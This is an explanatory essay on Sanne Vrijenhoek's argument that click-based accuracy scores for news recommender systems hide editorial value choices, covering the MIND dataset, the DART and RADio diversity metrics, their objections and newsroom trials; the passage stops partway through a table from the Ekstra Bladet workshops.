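# Sanne Vrijenhoek's critique of accuracy-centered recommender evaluation and the case for normative metrics

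## What does Vrijenhoek say that accuracy scores hide?

Sanne Vrijenhoek, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, studies how to evaluate news recommender systems at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law. These systems choose which articles a news site or app shows each reader. In her doctoral thesis, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, Vrijenhoek (2026) argues that developers mostly grade the systems on how well they predict clicks, and that these grades leave out much of what an editor would want to know about a selection of news.

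### How a recommender ranks the news

The BBC publishes about 200 items a day, more than anyone will read. A recommender system ranks candidate articles for one reader and is designed to put what that reader will want near the top. Content-based systems recommend articles that resemble the ones the reader opened before. Collaborative filtering uses what people with similar reading habits opened. Recent systems are often neural networks that combine both methods.

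Developers train such a network on a log of past visits, which records the articles shown on each visit and the ones the reader clicked. Training adjusts the network until clicked articles tend to get higher scores than the ones the reader passed over. The developers then test the network on visits left out of training, and accuracy is how well its ranking predicts the clicks in those visits.

A common accuracy score is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. In the usual version, each clicked article earns credit equal to 1 divided by log₂(position + 1), so articles lower in the list earn less. Dividing the total by the highest total possible for that visit gives a number between 0 and 1. If a reader clicked one article, a system that ranked it first scores 1, and a system that ranked it third scores 1/log₂4, or 0.5. The article's subject doesn't affect the score, so a report on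 a budget vote and a recipe for soup earn the same credit at the same position.

### Where the target comes from

Predicting clicks is a choice. In *Recommenders with a mission*, the conference paper that opened this line of work, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) argued that the available data and business needs often determine that choice, with the democratic task of the media coming second. On Recsperts, Vrijenhoek is fairly sympathetic to the newsrooms. They sell advertising, so clicks bring in money, while the return on a more varied selection is hard to show. Small newspapers have too few staff and articles to run experiments.

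A scene in the newsroom ethnography *Designing What's News* suggests how a target can carry over from one project to another. A data scientist opens a spreadsheet of past clicks and the recommendations computed from them. The recommendations come from a sister project with a commercial aim, and the newsroom's own project starts from the same base algorithm.

Academic researchers inherit the same target from the data they use. In *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025), the legal scholar Max van Drunen and Vrijenhoek reviewed the technical literature from 2022 to 2024 and found 171 papers that built and tested a news recommendation model. Of these, 98 used MIND, the Microsoft News Dataset. Three other public news datasets each appeared in more than five papers.

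| Dataset | Papers using it | Where the clicks come from | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 98 | MSN News, an aggregator | 12 October to 22 November 2019 |
| Adressa | 31 | Adresseavisen, a Norwegian local paper | January to March 2017 |
| EB-NeRD | 9 | Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid | 27 April to 8 June 2023 |
| Globo | 6 | G1, a Brazilian news portal | 1 to 16 October 2017 |

Only about 30% of the articles in MIND are news, and the rest cover topics such as sports, lifestyle and food. The share is lower in EB-NeRD, at 28,000 of 125,000 articles. None of the four datasets labels the viewpoint an article expresses, and three lack the full text that researchers might use to work it out. MIND provided links to the articles instead, but they had stopped working by May 2025. MIND's user identifiers also reset after 24 hours, so researchers can't follow a reader for longer than that. None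 of the datasets covers a national election. Ekstra Bladet chose the six weeks in EB-NeRD partly to avoid one, because people's reading behaviour is unusual during elections.

A researcher who wants to train a model on something other than the next click therefore has little data to work with. A model does well on MIND by predicting what MSN visitors clicked in the autumn of 2019, and van Drunen and Vrijenhoek call this "not a neutral measure of success".

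This seems to influence newsrooms too, but nobody has measured how much. News organisations train on their own logs rather than on MIND, but they borrow algorithms and tend to choose ones rated highly in the literature. The dataset study's one example is Ekstra Bladet, which ran two recommenders using published methods but trained both on data from its own readers. A newsroom could also retrain a borrowed method on a different target.

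Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2024) used the Ekstra Bladet data for the 2024 edition of the annual competition at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems. They tried to widen the target beyond accuracy, and the subtitle of their paper, *RecSys Challenge 2024*, includes the phrase "balancing accuracy and editorial values". But the task was to predict which article a reader would pick from a given list, and the team with the highest area under the curve won. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen clicked article ranks above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Teams could report other qualities but gained no points for them. Heitz, Inel and Vrijenhoek (2024), who entered a submission that put diversity first, describe the trouble they had with it in *Recommendations for the recommenders* and call the set-up "a missed opportunity".

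### Clicks that follow from earlier rankings

Readers can only click on articles the system shows them. They choose mostly from the top of its ranking, and their choices become training data for the system's next version. In the 2021 version of their paper, Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that the data therefore mix what readers like with what the system showed them, and that readers end up with more and more of the same.

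The MIND dataset provides some support for the first point. In its validation set, lifestyle pieces make up 4.8% of all articles but 17.1% of the candidates that MSN showed readers and 17.8% of the clicks. A model trained on those clicks reflects MSN's selection as well as readers' taste. Microsoft's paper on the dataset does not explain how MSN made the selection.

The evidence for the second point, the self-confirming loop, is weaker. Einarsson, Petrucci and colleagues (2025), in *I must have clicked on something*, regard it as debunked, citing studies in which recommenders slightly reduced the variety of news people saw and one in which variety increased. Damian Trilling, a communication scholar who sat on Vrijenhoek's doctoral committee, takes a similar view in the European Research Council's *News beyond the echo chamber*. He says that some systems narrow what people see and others broaden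 it, and that readers still decide how closely to follow the recommendations. Public datasets cannot settle the question because they cover only weeks, and a loop takes time to develop. The argument about contaminated training data does not depend on filter bubbles, and it is the one that matters for how much a newsroom can learn from an accuracy score.

### Two models, one score

The best-known demonstration in the thesis compares LSTUR and NRMS, two neural models that Microsoft tested on MIND. Their NDCG scores are 0.413 and 0.416, so a developer going by accuracy would have little reason to prefer either. Microsoft published these scores, and Vrijenhoek's own runs produced similar but not identical ones. She then counted the categories of each model's five highest-ranked articles. The category figures are percentages.

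| Category | Candidates | Reading history | Clicks | LSTUR top five | NRMS top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 27.9 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 19.8 |
| Sports | 16.3 | 14.3 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 25.4 |
| Lifestyle | 17.1 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| Food and drink | 6.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Finance | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The two NDCG scores do not show how each topic's share changed between the candidates, the clicks and the models' top five. Sports had a much larger share of clicks than of candidates, and both models increased that share slightly. Readers clicked on finance about half as often as its share of the candidates would suggest, and the models then reduced its share further, LSTUR by roughly a third and NRMS by more than half. The models probably did this because sorting by click probability does not preserve proportions. An article slightly less likely to be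 clicked than its rivals repeatedly ranks below them, so a small gap in appeal becomes a large gap in exposure. Food and drink had a larger share of the top five than of either clicks or candidates.

These numbers call for some caution because the validation set covers a single day, 15 November 2019, and Vrijenhoek notes that one big event can increase both the supply of a category and the interest in it. In the six days of training data, the shares differ much less: finance has 9.6% of the candidates, 8.7% of the clicks, and 8.5% and 7.8% of the two top fives. The models had learned from those clicks, which makes them look better in this comparison. Still, the finance figures for 15 November are better read as proof that a shift like this can go unnoticed than as an estimate of its usual size.

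The two models look similar in the table, but they differ more in what they rank first. In *Do you MIND?*, an earlier analysis of the same day, Vrijenhoek (2023) found that NRMS put a news article in first place 28% of the time and LSTUR 22%. For food and drink, the figures were 15% and 10%. But in that analysis NRMS also had more news in its top five than LSTUR, 23% against 21%, while in the thesis it has less. The sports shares also changed, from 23% and 22% to 27.5% and 25.4%. A new training run might explain these changes, and if it does, which model recommends more news depends partly on chance.

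Evidence from outside Vrijenhoek's group also supports the main claim. Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2025), in *Why Design Choices Matter in Recommender Systems*, looked back at the RecSys competition and reported that the leading models had similar accuracy but differed markedly on other measures.

### Value choice or accident?

A tie in accuracy doesn't necessarily conceal a judgement about what people ought to read. Vrijenhoek writes of "arbitrary design choices", and "arbitrary" seems the right word for the differences between models. Nothing suggests that anyone who built NRMS wanted readers to see less finance. Many different rankings can also reach an NDCG of about 0.41, since it is far from the maximum of 1, and much of the difference between two models comes from their making different mistakes. Better prediction would reduce how much equally accurate models can differ, but wouldn't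 eliminate the differences, because the score ignores the order of the articles nobody clicked.

Both models gave news and finance less space in the top five than the candidate list did, and this shared pattern is harder to put down to accident. A live experiment found a similar lean. *Algorithmic agenda-setting* (Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg, 2024) studied Ekstra Bladet's recommenders during the 2022 Danish general election (the thesis in one place gives the year as 2019). It compared 63,721 readers who received personalised recommendations with 16,051 who did not. Those who received them saw more soft news, such as sport and celebrities, less politics and economics, and a narrower range of topics, political actors and issues. The effects were statistically significant but small, and they came partly from the re-ranking and partly from changes in what people went on to read. Small effects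 can still matter in an election if the same kind of politician keeps getting the extra exposure.

The value choice is easier to see in the decision to set clicks as the target than in the comparison of LSTUR with NRMS. A newsroom makes another value choice when it learns that two equally accurate models recommend different things and picks one without examining how their recommendations differ.

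### Why the usual diversity score does not help much

Recommender researchers have known since at least 2001 that lists built on similarity become monotonous, and they have a standard measure for it. Intra-list distance is the average dissimilarity between pairs of items in one list. For a list R recommended to user u, containing |R| articles:

ILD(R|u) = 2 / (|R| × (|R| − 1)) × Σ d(iₖ, iₗ), summed over all pairs with l < k

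Here d(iₖ, iₗ) is the distance between two articles. The sum includes each pair once, and the fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs. Three articles with pairwise distances of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 score 0.6.

The formula is appealing largely because it works for films, songs and job candidates as well as for news, but to be that general it has to leave d unspecified. Developers often define d by comparing the words of two texts, so a list with a football report, a soup recipe and a celebrity divorce scores as very diverse. Three articles that disagree about the same immigration bill share a vocabulary and score lower, though a reader would learn more from them about the dispute. The formula also doesn't specify how much difference is right, and it ignores what the reader saw yesterday and what else the outlet published. When Vrijenhoek computed it on MIND with word-based distances,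 the four neural models all scored between 0.98 and 0.99, so close to the maximum that the score is not much help in choosing between them.

### In defence of the click

There is still a good case for using clicks. A click records a reader's choice among articles, whereas people can tell a survey they want more foreign news without having to read any. Clicks exist for every visitor, including those who would never fill in a questionnaire. And a researcher or editor who overrules them needs some authority to do so. Vrijenhoek works with four models of democracy. Under the liberal one, citizens know best what they need, and a feed of cat videos and celebrity news is perfectly acceptable if they choose it freely. She does not rank that model below the other three.

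Readers do not seem strongly opposed to personalised news, either. Einarsson and colleagues showed 24 Ekstra Bladet readers recommendations computed from their own reading on the site. Most liked the idea of news selected on past behaviour because they thought it would save them time and bring niche subjects forward. In a Dutch survey, *Interested in Diversity*, younger and less educated users showed little concern for diversity in recommendations.

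But the same 24 readers also gave reasons not to take clicks at face value. One man opened an article about gay men in long-term relationships with women because he found the social question interesting, and the site showed him naked women for days afterwards. A woman who follows football got stories about a club she dislikes. Several described headlines that withhold the point of the story, so people click to learn what it is about and then find they do not care. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that clicks, reading time and scrolling are "vulnerable proxies" for relevance, which also depends on whether someone is at work, commuting or at home on a Sunday.

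The finance figures are a problem for accuracy even without an appeal to democratic theory. If clicks show exactly what readers want, finance should get something like the 3.5% of attention that readers gave it, but the models gave it 2.4% and 1.5%. One day's data is weak evidence, but in general a system can accurately predict the likeliest next click and still underserve the interests that clicks reveal. So even if clicks are good evidence of preference, that doesn't automatically justify a ranking that maximises the chance of the next click.

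Building on the work of media-law scholar Natali Helberger, Vrijenhoek argues that a system able to narrow someone's reading could also widen it. She does not want to go back to one front page for everybody, because human editors know what suits large groups but cannot allow for what one person already understands or finds overwhelming. Interest in news fell from 63% in 2017 to 51% in 2022, according to the Reuters Institute figures she cites in *Do you MIND?*, and by 2024 almost 40% of those surveyed were avoiding at least some of it. She also does not treat soft news as a failure, since the right light article may lead someone to heavier ones.

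On the Recsperts podcast, Vrijenhoek asks listeners to imagine having a personal news editor who decides each day what they should read to understand the world well. Besides knowing what they are likely to click, that editor would need a view of what news is for, and this view will differ between a commercial tabloid and a public broadcaster.

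## How are democratic theory and media law turned into metrics?

Vrijenhoek bases her view of the purpose of news on European media policy and democratic theory. The Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation of 46 European states, treats media diversity as a way to promote democratic values rather than a goal in itself. Vrijenhoek and colleagues start from the same position and call diversity "a concept with a mission". Deciding how varied a list of articles should be therefore requires first choosing which democratic value the variety should serve. The Council's position doesn't settle that choice, because people who agree that news should support democracy still disagree about what citizens should do in a democracy.

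### Four kinds of democratic recommender

In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) described four models of democracy and the kind of recommender that would suit each. An immigration bill before parliament shows how they differ.

In the liberal model, citizens' main political task is to vote, and between elections they may read what they like. A liberal recommender follows each reader's interests. The outlet only has to make sure that people hear about crises and, before an election, the main issues, whether through the recommender or elsewhere on its site. A football fan might therefore see nothing about the bill for weeks. Helberger adds that readers should be able to adjust the recommender and give up some relevance for more privacy.

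In the participatory model, citizens take an active part in public life and need to know about common issues even when these don't interest them. Everyone would see something about a major bill, for example, though not necessarily the same article, because a participatory recommender matches difficulty and style to the reader. It gives political views space in proportion to their support in society, and can include some articles emotional enough to get people involved.

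In the deliberative model, people form their opinions through discussion. A deliberative recommender gives the competing positions on the bill equal space, however popular they are, and favours calm, reasoned articles. It can use data on a reader's views to find arguments the reader has not seen.

The critical model grew out of the objection that the deliberative model's emphasis on calm reasoning hides inequality and favours people who already have a voice. A critical recommender gives prominence to marginalised people, in this case perhaps the migrants themselves. It allows anger and provocation, but not hate speech or conspiracy theories. Helberger only sketches this model and thinks such a recommender is unlikely to develop under normal market conditions.

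Helberger and Vrijenhoek say the news organisation should choose a model based on its own mission. These four models are not exhaustive. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, for example, makes a case for agonism, which values continuing political conflict as long as opponents don't become enemies.

### Liberal by default

According to Vrijenhoek, most current recommender systems are "inadvertently" in line with the liberal model. Helberger had said something similar about the first wave of recommenders, on social media and in early news personalisation. A recommender built to maximise clicks lets readers' preferences largely decide what appears, whether or not anyone involved has liberal theory in mind.

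This seems right about the target but too generous to the systems. Helberger considers a liberal recommender legitimate only if readers can get political information elsewhere and the system respects their privacy and autonomy. She also finds preselected recommendations suspect from a liberal point of view when readers can neither understand nor influence them. A ranking that is trained on tracked clicks and has no settings does poorly by that standard. The Ekstra Bladet interviews suggested that it may not serve readers' preferences well either.

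### The five DART metrics

To make the models measurable, Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five metrics, known as the DART metrics.

Calibration measures how much a reader's recommendations differ from what that reader has read before. Vrijenhoek and her co-authors apply it separately to topics and complexity, since someone who reads expert analysis of politics may want simpler articles about medicine. Fragmentation measures how little different readers' recommendations overlap. It compares news stories rather than individual articles, so two people who get different reports on the same immigration bill still share a story.

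Activation measures the strength of emotion in the recommended articles, on the assumption that emotional writing makes people more willing to act. Representation measures the balance of opinions and perspectives. Alternative Voices measures the presence of people from minority or marginalised groups, so unlike Representation, it concerns who is speaking rather than what they say.

Law has its most direct influence on Alternative Voices, because somebody has to decide who counts as a minority. The authors refer to the 1992 UN Minorities Declaration, which covers national, ethnic, religious and linguistic groups. They note that no definition has international agreement and that in practice people often add gender identity, disability and sexual orientation. For the other metrics, law supplies a reason to measure diversity but not the value to aim for, which comes from the democratic models:

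| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative Voices | – | Medium | – | High |

A dash means that the model implies no particular value. "Low" Calibration means a small distance, so the recommendations closely match the reader's history. The first version of this table used "high" for a close match, which can cause confusion when comparing the papers. For Representation, "reflective" means that views get space in proportion to how common they are, "equal" that they all get the same space, and "inverse" that the rarest get the most. None of the entries is numerical, and the authors do not intend the metrics as thresholds.

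### Replacing five formulas with one

The first formulas were hard to compare. Calibration ranged from 0 to infinity, Activation could be negative, and Alternative Voices was a ratio. A score of 1 meant perfect balance on Alternative Voices, no overlap at all on Fragmentation, and a moderate distance on Calibration, so an editor would have needed a separate explanation for each. Four of the five formulas also ignored the order of the recommendation list, so an article counted the same in first place as in tenth, where far fewer readers would notice it.

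Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, therefore rewrote all five as rank-aware divergences. The method first turns the recommendations into a distribution Q, such as 60% politics and 40% sports. It then turns whatever they are compared with into a second distribution, P, which the authors call the context. For Calibration the context is the reader's history, and for Fragmentation it is another reader's recommendations. For the other three it is the supply of available articles. The score is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and Q:

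D(P, Q) = −Σ M(x) log₂ M(x) + ½ Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂ Q(x), where M(x) = (P(x) + Q(x)) / 2

Each sum runs over the categories x, and M is the average of the distributions P and Q. The entropy of M, −Σ M(x) log₂ M(x), measures how evenly M is spread over the categories. The formula subtracts the average of the entropies of P and Q from the entropy of M. If P and Q are identical, M is the same as both and the result is 0. If they have no category in common, the result is 1.

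RADio uses the square root of this number, which also lies between 0 and 1 and behaves like an ordinary distance. The distance between two distributions is the same in both directions and is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

RADio gives each recommended article a weight of 1 divided by its position in the list, so the second article counts half as much as the first, and the tenth counts a tenth as much. It uses this discount, which is steeper than the one in NDCG, because readers interact with only a small fraction of the articles on a news site. A category's share of the list is the sum of its articles' weights divided by the sum of all the weights. In the reading history, recent articles get more weight than old ones. The supply of articles has no order, so each article in it counts equally.

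Suppose a reader's history, after weighting, is half sports and half politics, and the system recommends a sports article, a politics article and another sports article, in that order. Their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so sports has 1.333 of the total 1.833, a share of 0.727. Ignoring a small smoothing step, the divergence from the history is 0.040, and its square root gives a distance of about 0.20.

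If the politics article moves to the top, the share of sports drops to 0.455 and the distance to about 0.04, although the reader gets the same three articles. Without rank weights, sports would make up two thirds of the list in either order, and both lists would score about 0.14. The intra-list distance would also be the same in either order.

Designing a new metric in this framework requires three choices: which feature to measure, what to compare it with, and whether the divergence should be high or low. An outlet that wants to help readers follow their interests might aim for low divergence between the topics it recommends and those in the reader's history. One that wants to show readers new perspectives might aim for high divergence between the viewpoints it recommends and those in the reader's history. In *RADio-*, Vrijenhoek (2025) presents a simplified version of the code that lets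 users make these choices themselves.

### What the metrics showed on MIND

The authors tested RADio on four neural models trained to predict clicks on MIND, which has limited hard news, and on two simple baselines. One baseline ranked the candidate articles by their number of clicks, and the other picked at random. Software estimated features such as emotional tone and the presence of politicians from the article texts, with rough methods. These are the average scores for the top ten articles:

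| Recommender | Calibration (topic) | Calibration (complexity) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative Voices | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 0.585 | 0.363 | 0.905 | 0.182 | 0.126 | 0.041 | 0.413 |
| NAML | 0.571 | 0.359 | 0.884 | 0.184 | 0.123 | 0.038 | 0.409 |
| NPA | 0.584 | 0.362 | 0.898 | 0.184 | 0.136 | 0.039 | 0.407 |
| NRMS | 0.566 | 0.355 | 0.887 | 0.179 | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.416 |
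| Most popular | 0.653 | 0.348 | 0.892 | 0.195 | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.275 |
| Random | 0.664 | 0.398 | 0.944 | 0.272 | 0.258 | 0.070 | 0.295 |

The four neural models have similar accuracy, with NDCG between 0.407 and 0.416, and similar scores on the normative metrics. This slightly weakens the argument that models with equal accuracy can differ in important ways. The authors did not repeat the training to measure how much scores vary between runs, so the small gaps between the models may be due to chance. Two models can also be equally far from a reader's history in different directions, one recommending too much sport and the other too much food, and an average distance would not show that difference.

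The neural models match readers' histories better than random selection does, as one would expect of liberal recommenders, but the improvement is modest. They score between 0.566 and 0.585, compared with 0.664 for random selection, where lower scores mean a closer match. Fragmentation is high for every recommender, even the popularity-based one, which might be expected to show everyone the same stories. This is probably because each recommender could only reorder the candidates MSN had already chosen for that reader.

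The same scores can support different normative conclusions. In 2022, Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggested that the neural models could suit a public broadcaster with participatory aims, because they scored lower than the random baseline on Fragmentation and Activation. The thesis replaces this example with an outlet that wants to help people find topics they like, and points to the models' low Calibration. Low Calibration for topics conflicts with the participatory model, which requires it to be high.

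### Why not pick articles at random?

The random baseline has the highest divergence on every normative metric. Under the critical model, a recommender should have high Activation, high Alternative Voices and an unusual balance of viewpoints, so random selection seems to suit this model best. Vrijenhoek considers a large media organisation that sets aside a small section of its site for "A different perspective" and finds that the neural models would not serve it well. But she and her co-authors call the conclusion in favour of random selection moot, and say that developers should improve on these scores by adjusting the trade-offs in the system or optimising for the metrics directly.

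This reason is rather weak. A better one follows from the formula, because a divergence measures how much two distributions differ but not in which direction. Suppose that 10% of the people mentioned in the available articles belong to a minority. Ignoring rank weights, a list that mentions no minority members would score about 0.23 on Alternative Voices, and so would a list in which they make up 31% of the mentions. A critical recommender should produce the second list, but the score is the same for both. The original ratio would be different for each list, so RADio lost some information in adopting a common scale.

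The first paper avoided this problem for Representation. To aim for an inverse balance of opinions, it used a comparison distribution that gave the rarest opinions the largest share, with low divergence from it as the target. The MIND experiment compared the lists with the existing supply, so the high random score shows that the lists differed from the supply but doesn't show that they favoured neglected opinions.

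Chance alone can also produce divergence. Across many lists, random selection reproduces the supply almost exactly. In the thesis's count for 15 November, news made up 23.3% of both the candidates and the random top five. But RADio scores each list separately and then averages the scores. Ten articles picked at random will rarely have the same proportions as the supply, and a list with too much politics does not cancel out one with too little. This explains why the random baseline scores well above zero, but not why it scores higher than the neural models, whose lists are just as short. High divergence is desirable only if the recommendations differ from the context in the way the newsroom intended.

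### Many versions of Calibration

Even when a newsroom knows what it wants, it can calculate the same metric in several ways. The extended article, *RADio* (2024), keeps the recommendations fixed and varies only how it calculates topic Calibration. It uses MIND's six days of training data, which would be a poor basis for judging the models but works for comparing versions of a metric.

With broad categories such as sports and news, the average distance was around 0.6. With subcategories such as American football and US politics, it rose to around 0.8, even though readers got the same recommendations. Adding each new click to the reader's history made the scores slightly lower and mostly steadier. Some of that drop may have occurred because the models had trained on those clicks.

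Another version combined each reader's current recommendations with earlier ones. The distance then fell over time, by 0.06 on average for the neural models and by 0.03 for random selection. A longer list is more likely to include the small categories in a reader's history, so even a random recommender seems to get better at matching its readers. This version may still be the fairest for news, since no single list can cover all of a reader's interests on a day when one event dominates.

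Averaging the distance for each reader shows whether the system consistently fails some people, which an overall average would hide. Measuring the distance from the outlet's general supply, instead of from the reader's history, shows which readers receive a selection far from what the outlet usually offers.

Rank weights and list length matter as well. If RADio scores the whole candidate list without rank weights, Activation, Representation and Alternative Voices are all zero, because reordering the list doesn't change which items are in it. The choice of divergence has a smaller effect. Vrijenhoek reports that Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure behind the original Calibration metric, ranks the recommenders in the same order as Jensen-Shannon divergence. But in the thesis's figures, the popularity baseline swaps places with some of the neural models on Fragmentation and Representation.

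A Calibration score of 0.6 therefore means little unless the newsroom also records how it calculated the score. The authors ask for a justification of every design choice that editors and managers, as well as developers, can follow.

They also want newsrooms to use these metrics alongside accuracy. The random baseline shows why, since it has high divergence but an NDCG of only 0.295. In the longer term, they would like systems to optimise for normative diversity directly, for instance by reordering recommendations so that a reader's selection approaches the chosen distribution over time. Existing methods for diversifying a list mostly use distances between pairs of articles, whereas a divergence depends on the whole list, and they say optimising for it will take more theoretical work.

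## What are the objections, and how have the metrics fared in use?

The metrics only work if software can detect features such as a political viewpoint or a minority voice in an article. Many objections stem from this requirement, and Vrijenhoek and her co-authors raised several themselves.

### What the software measures

The MIND experiment counted a person named in an article as a "minority voice" if the software could not link them to a Wikipedia page. This measures fame rather than minority status, so a well-known politician from an ethnic minority counts as a majority voice, and an unknown witness to a car crash counts as a minority voice.

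Activation has a similar problem. Vrijenhoek and colleagues used the strength of an article's sentiment, whether positive or negative, to approximate how much the article would arouse a reader. An obituary and a call to join a protest can get the same score, though only the second is meant to prompt action.

To measure Representation, the software looked for names in the text, matched them to entries in the database Wikidata, and checked whether each person was a politician and for which party. In *RADio-*, Vrijenhoek explains that the software may recognise "Barack Obama" but miss "President Obama", and that an election can make the party data out of date. The team had no correctly labelled articles to check against, so nobody knows the error rate. Even perfect matching would only show which parties an article mentions, so an article attacking a party would still add to that party's share.

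Vrijenhoek says the team knew these proxies were inexact and used them to show how the framework could work. That is a fair defence of a prototype, but the inexact proxies make the MIND scores for these three metrics weak evidence about viewpoints, minorities or calls to action. Topic Calibration is more reliable because its categories come with the dataset.

Even with better labels, the formula would treat all categories as equally different from each other. If a reader's history is entirely moderate left, a list of only far-left articles and a list of only far-right articles both get the maximum distance of 1. The same happens with numerical features such as complexity, which the code sorts into ten bins by default without recording which bins are close together.

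A skewed supply of articles can also go unnoticed. If an outlet hardly ever quotes migrants, recommendations that hardly ever quote them will match the supply almost perfectly. Comparing the list with an outside source, such as the parties' seats in parliament, can reveal some such gaps. But a recommender can't fill them, because it can only choose from what the newsroom has published.

### Can a formula capture a contested idea?

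Researchers on algorithmic fairness use "formalism trap" for the mistaken assumption that a formula can settle the meaning of a contested social idea. Vrijenhoek accepts that the risk is real. Theories refined over decades lose their nuance when turned into numbers, a process she calls "rather painful". Her reply, taken from an article by Helberger and others, is that an algorithm far from the ideal can still aim to be more inclusive.

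The alternative to a diversity score is usually another formula, which also helps Vrijenhoek's case. A newsroom that rejects every such score may still rank its articles by predicted clicks. But this doesn't show that any particular diversity score is good enough to act on.

Møller Hartley and Petrucci, of Roskilde University, object to the assumptions behind the research. For *Diversifying for Democracy*, they analysed 57 papers on diversity in news recommenders. They presented the results in 2024 at NORMalize, a workshop series that Vrijenhoek helped to start. They found that researchers, including those behind the RADio paper, mostly assume diversity is good for democracy without arguing for it. In their view, the field also reduces political viewpoints to left and right, neglects what lifestyle journalism adds to public life, and leaves computer scientists to solve a problem that belongs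 to journalists and editors.

Some of these objections do not fit Vrijenhoek's work very well. She starts from four explicit models of democracy, sees value in soft news, and wants editors involved from the beginning. The critics also object that most research looks at one news site at a time, while people read several, and this is harder to answer. The thesis itself cites an average of seven outlets per adult in the UK. Someone who follows politics elsewhere may not need more of it from a tabloid, but none of the DART metrics accounts for reading on other sites.

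### Who decides what readers should see?

Letting each news organisation choose its own democratic model avoids imposing one view of democracy on every outlet, but it gives the decision to companies with commercial interests. Vrijenhoek concedes that a recommender built on editorial values will not necessarily benefit society, especially when the outlet depends on advertising.

Vrijenhoek lists readers' small role in this process as a limitation, but she still thinks researchers should start with editors. In the studies she cites, readers had trouble telling diversified recommendations from ordinary ones, overestimated how much news they consumed, and hardly used the controls they were given. These findings suggest that a settings menu is not enough. They do not show that editors know what readers need, and people who never open the settings may still object to being steered.

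A survey by Pascal Schneiders and Andreas Riedl, reported in Bruns's *Challenges for Diversity-Focussed News Recommender Systems* (2026), found that diversity-oriented recommenders were among the most popular types overall, but people with the least varied news diets wanted them least. Schneiders and Riedl warned that these readers might find such recommenders patronising. The survey asked about diversity-oriented recommenders in general, not Vrijenhoek's metrics, but it suggests that these readers would object most.

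Whether this kind of steering is manipulation seems to depend on whether the outlet tells readers what it is aiming for and lets them opt out. Influence alone can't be the test, because every ranking influences what people read, including a ranking by clicks. The question arises only when a newsroom optimises for diversity, since measuring it does not steer anyone. Vrijenhoek says more thought is needed on whether such nudging is desirable.

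Some goals would also require sensitive data. To help readers recognise themselves in the news, a system might have to infer their ethnicity or sexual orientation, which Vrijenhoek calls "undesirable at best and unlawful at worst". She suggests that non-technical measures may work better, such as giving communities a choice of algorithms and a role in designing them.

### Gaming and ethics-washing

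An outlet could also use the metrics to look responsible without changing anything. Munn argued that AI ethics principles are so open to interpretation that companies can define them to suit themselves, and Vrijenhoek applies this objection to her own metrics. The calibration score, for example, depends on whether the outlet uses broad or narrow categories, so an outlet could report whichever score looked better.

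Vrijenhoek replies that defining a metric makes an organisation state exactly what it cares about and how it measures that, and that outsiders can then examine the definition without seeing the code. They can do so only if the organisation publishes the definition. She leaves the necessary safeguards to future research.

Optimising for a metric can cause problems even when everyone is honest. Vrijenhoek cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. Her example is a system designed to match the parties' support in society that ends up putting an article about the largest party first in every list.

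### Twelve practitioners and no shared definition

If newsrooms are to define diversity for themselves, it matters how much their staff agree on what it means. For *Diversity of What?* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at three Dutch public organisations between December 2022 and March 2023. Six worked at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation. Each was asked to act as a recommender system and choose a diverse set of 5 items from 15 while thinking aloud.

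The researchers had expected public organisations to have fairly settled and similar ideas of diversity. All but one of the participants tried to balance topics or categories, but their approaches otherwise varied widely. Some wanted the five items to differ from one another, while others looked for single items with several perspectives, such as a programme with guests from most major parties. Some wanted people to recognise themselves in the selection, while others wanted to introduce them to something new. Participants also differed on whether recommendations should reflect society or correct its imbalances. One library participant wanted to make up for a catalogue with many white male American authors.

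The authors conclude that a standard definition is unlikely. The study is small, and nine participants were men and eleven were white. The instructions were also deliberately vague and did not describe a reader, so some of the disagreement may come from people imagining different tasks. But one person at the broadcaster said that colleagues there also confused giving each viewer something different with showing one topic from several perspectives.

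This mostly supports RADio, which each organisation can adapt to its own goals, but it is a problem for the five DART metrics as a fixed set. Calibration, for instance, covers topics and complexity, while participants also talked about age, ethnicity and political opinion. Some of the participants' ideas don't fit RADio's formula either. Ignoring rank weights, five articles that each quote all five parties get the same Representation score as five articles that each quote a different party, although someone who reads only one article would see five parties quoted in the first case and one in the second.

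Defining diversity case by case also makes scores hard to compare across outlets. A good score can show that a broadcaster met its own goal, but not that its recommendations are more diverse than a competitor's.

### Four workshops at Ekstra Bladet

Vrijenhoek, Helberger and two colleagues tried this approach at Ekstra Bladet in four two-hour workshops. Seven to ten people from the technical, editorial, business and strategy teams attended each one. They discussed the newspaper's mission, set goals for its recommenders and designed metrics. The researchers then built a prototype with the newspaper's public dataset and presented it for comments a few months later. Only one editorial employee attended the second workshop, where the group set the goals.

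The participants designed the first four metrics in this table, and the researchers added the rest from the discussions:

| Metric | What the prototype measured | What the group wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Topic distribution | Divergence from the categories of everything published | Low |
| Surprise | Divergence from the topics in the reader's history | High |
| Niche interests | Articles in the bottom quarter by page views | More of them |
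| Newsworthiness | Share of hard news | High at the top of the page |
| Premium | Share of articles behind the paywall | Some, but not too many |
| Age | Days since publication | Low |
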